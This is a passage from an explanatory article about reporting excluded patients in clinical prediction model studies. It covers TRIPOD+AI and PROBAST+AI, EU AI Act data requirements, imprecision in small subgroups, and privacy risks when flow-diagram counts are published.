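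A study could satisfy TRIPOD+AI and still leave readers unsure whom it excluded. The checklist covers participants' characteristics and the amount of missing data, but it doesn't explicitly require a description of the people removed at each step. Researchers are free to add that description, since Collins and colleagues call the checklist a set of minimum recommendations. Ellen and colleagues report that STROBE-Equity, a guideline for observational studies, already recommends their style of diagram.

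TRIPOD+AI also has an item on what to do in practice when a predictor is unavailable, but it applies only to studies that develop a model. A team testing PREVENT in its own clinic could complete the checklist without considering patients who have no cholesterol result, even though it may be the only team that knows how many there are.

PROBAST+AI depends more on judgement. Its users first specify the intended population and setting, then answer each question on a scale from "yes" to "no". A "no" indicates possible bias but doesn't automatically give the study a poor rating. An assessor applying the Sutter results to all of a clinic's patients would have good reason to answer "probably no" on representativeness, since the filters kept only 48% of the people with no recorded disease. Someone interested only in patients with complete records could reasonably answer differently.

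The law may also require representative data. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to use relevant and representative data for training, validation and testing, according to the European Commission's *Article 10*. The law firm Cobalt gives 2 August 2028 as the date the high-risk rules start to apply to AI in medical devices.

### Small groups and privacy

Breaking counts down by subgroup can leave too few patients or events to support useful conclusions. Eastgate's 60 uninsured patients with complete records had four events, a rate of 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 16%. The clinic can't tell whether these patients had a lower event rate than the uninsured patients it dropped, or whether PREVENT is accurate for them. In the eICU example, five Native American patients were too few to assess a model's accuracy for that group.

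Moons and colleagues call this problem imprecision and distinguish it from bias. More data would narrow the interval, but the bias would remain if the data came through the same filter. A team that can't get more data could combine groups. Merging Eastgate's Medicaid and uninsured patients gives 18 events among 260 people kept (6.9%) and 51 among 540 dropped (9.4%). The merged rates are more precise but hide any difference between Medicaid and uninsured patients, and the gap between kept and dropped patients could still be due to chance.

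Reporting a small group with a wide confidence interval is better than omitting it, because readers may assume that the overall result applies to any group left out. TRIPOD+AI requires confidence intervals for subgroup results. Comparing many subgroups also produces some large differences by chance, so the team should name in advance the few comparisons it will rely on.

A flow diagram can also reveal private information. Suppose a small-town clinic reports 12 Native American patients before the prior-disease filter and 11 after it. Anyone who knows that the excluded patient attends the clinic may learn that this person has heart disease. Hiding counts below ten would not prevent this, because both counts are above ten and a reader can subtract them. The clinic would also need to hide small differences between steps, or publish broader categories and show the full table to reviewers in confidence.

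*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. It allows more organisations to process sensitive personal data for that purpose, now including those that use high-risk systems and the developers and users of other AI systems, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. The permission concerns analysing the data, so a hospital would still have to protect its patients' privacy when it publishes the counts.
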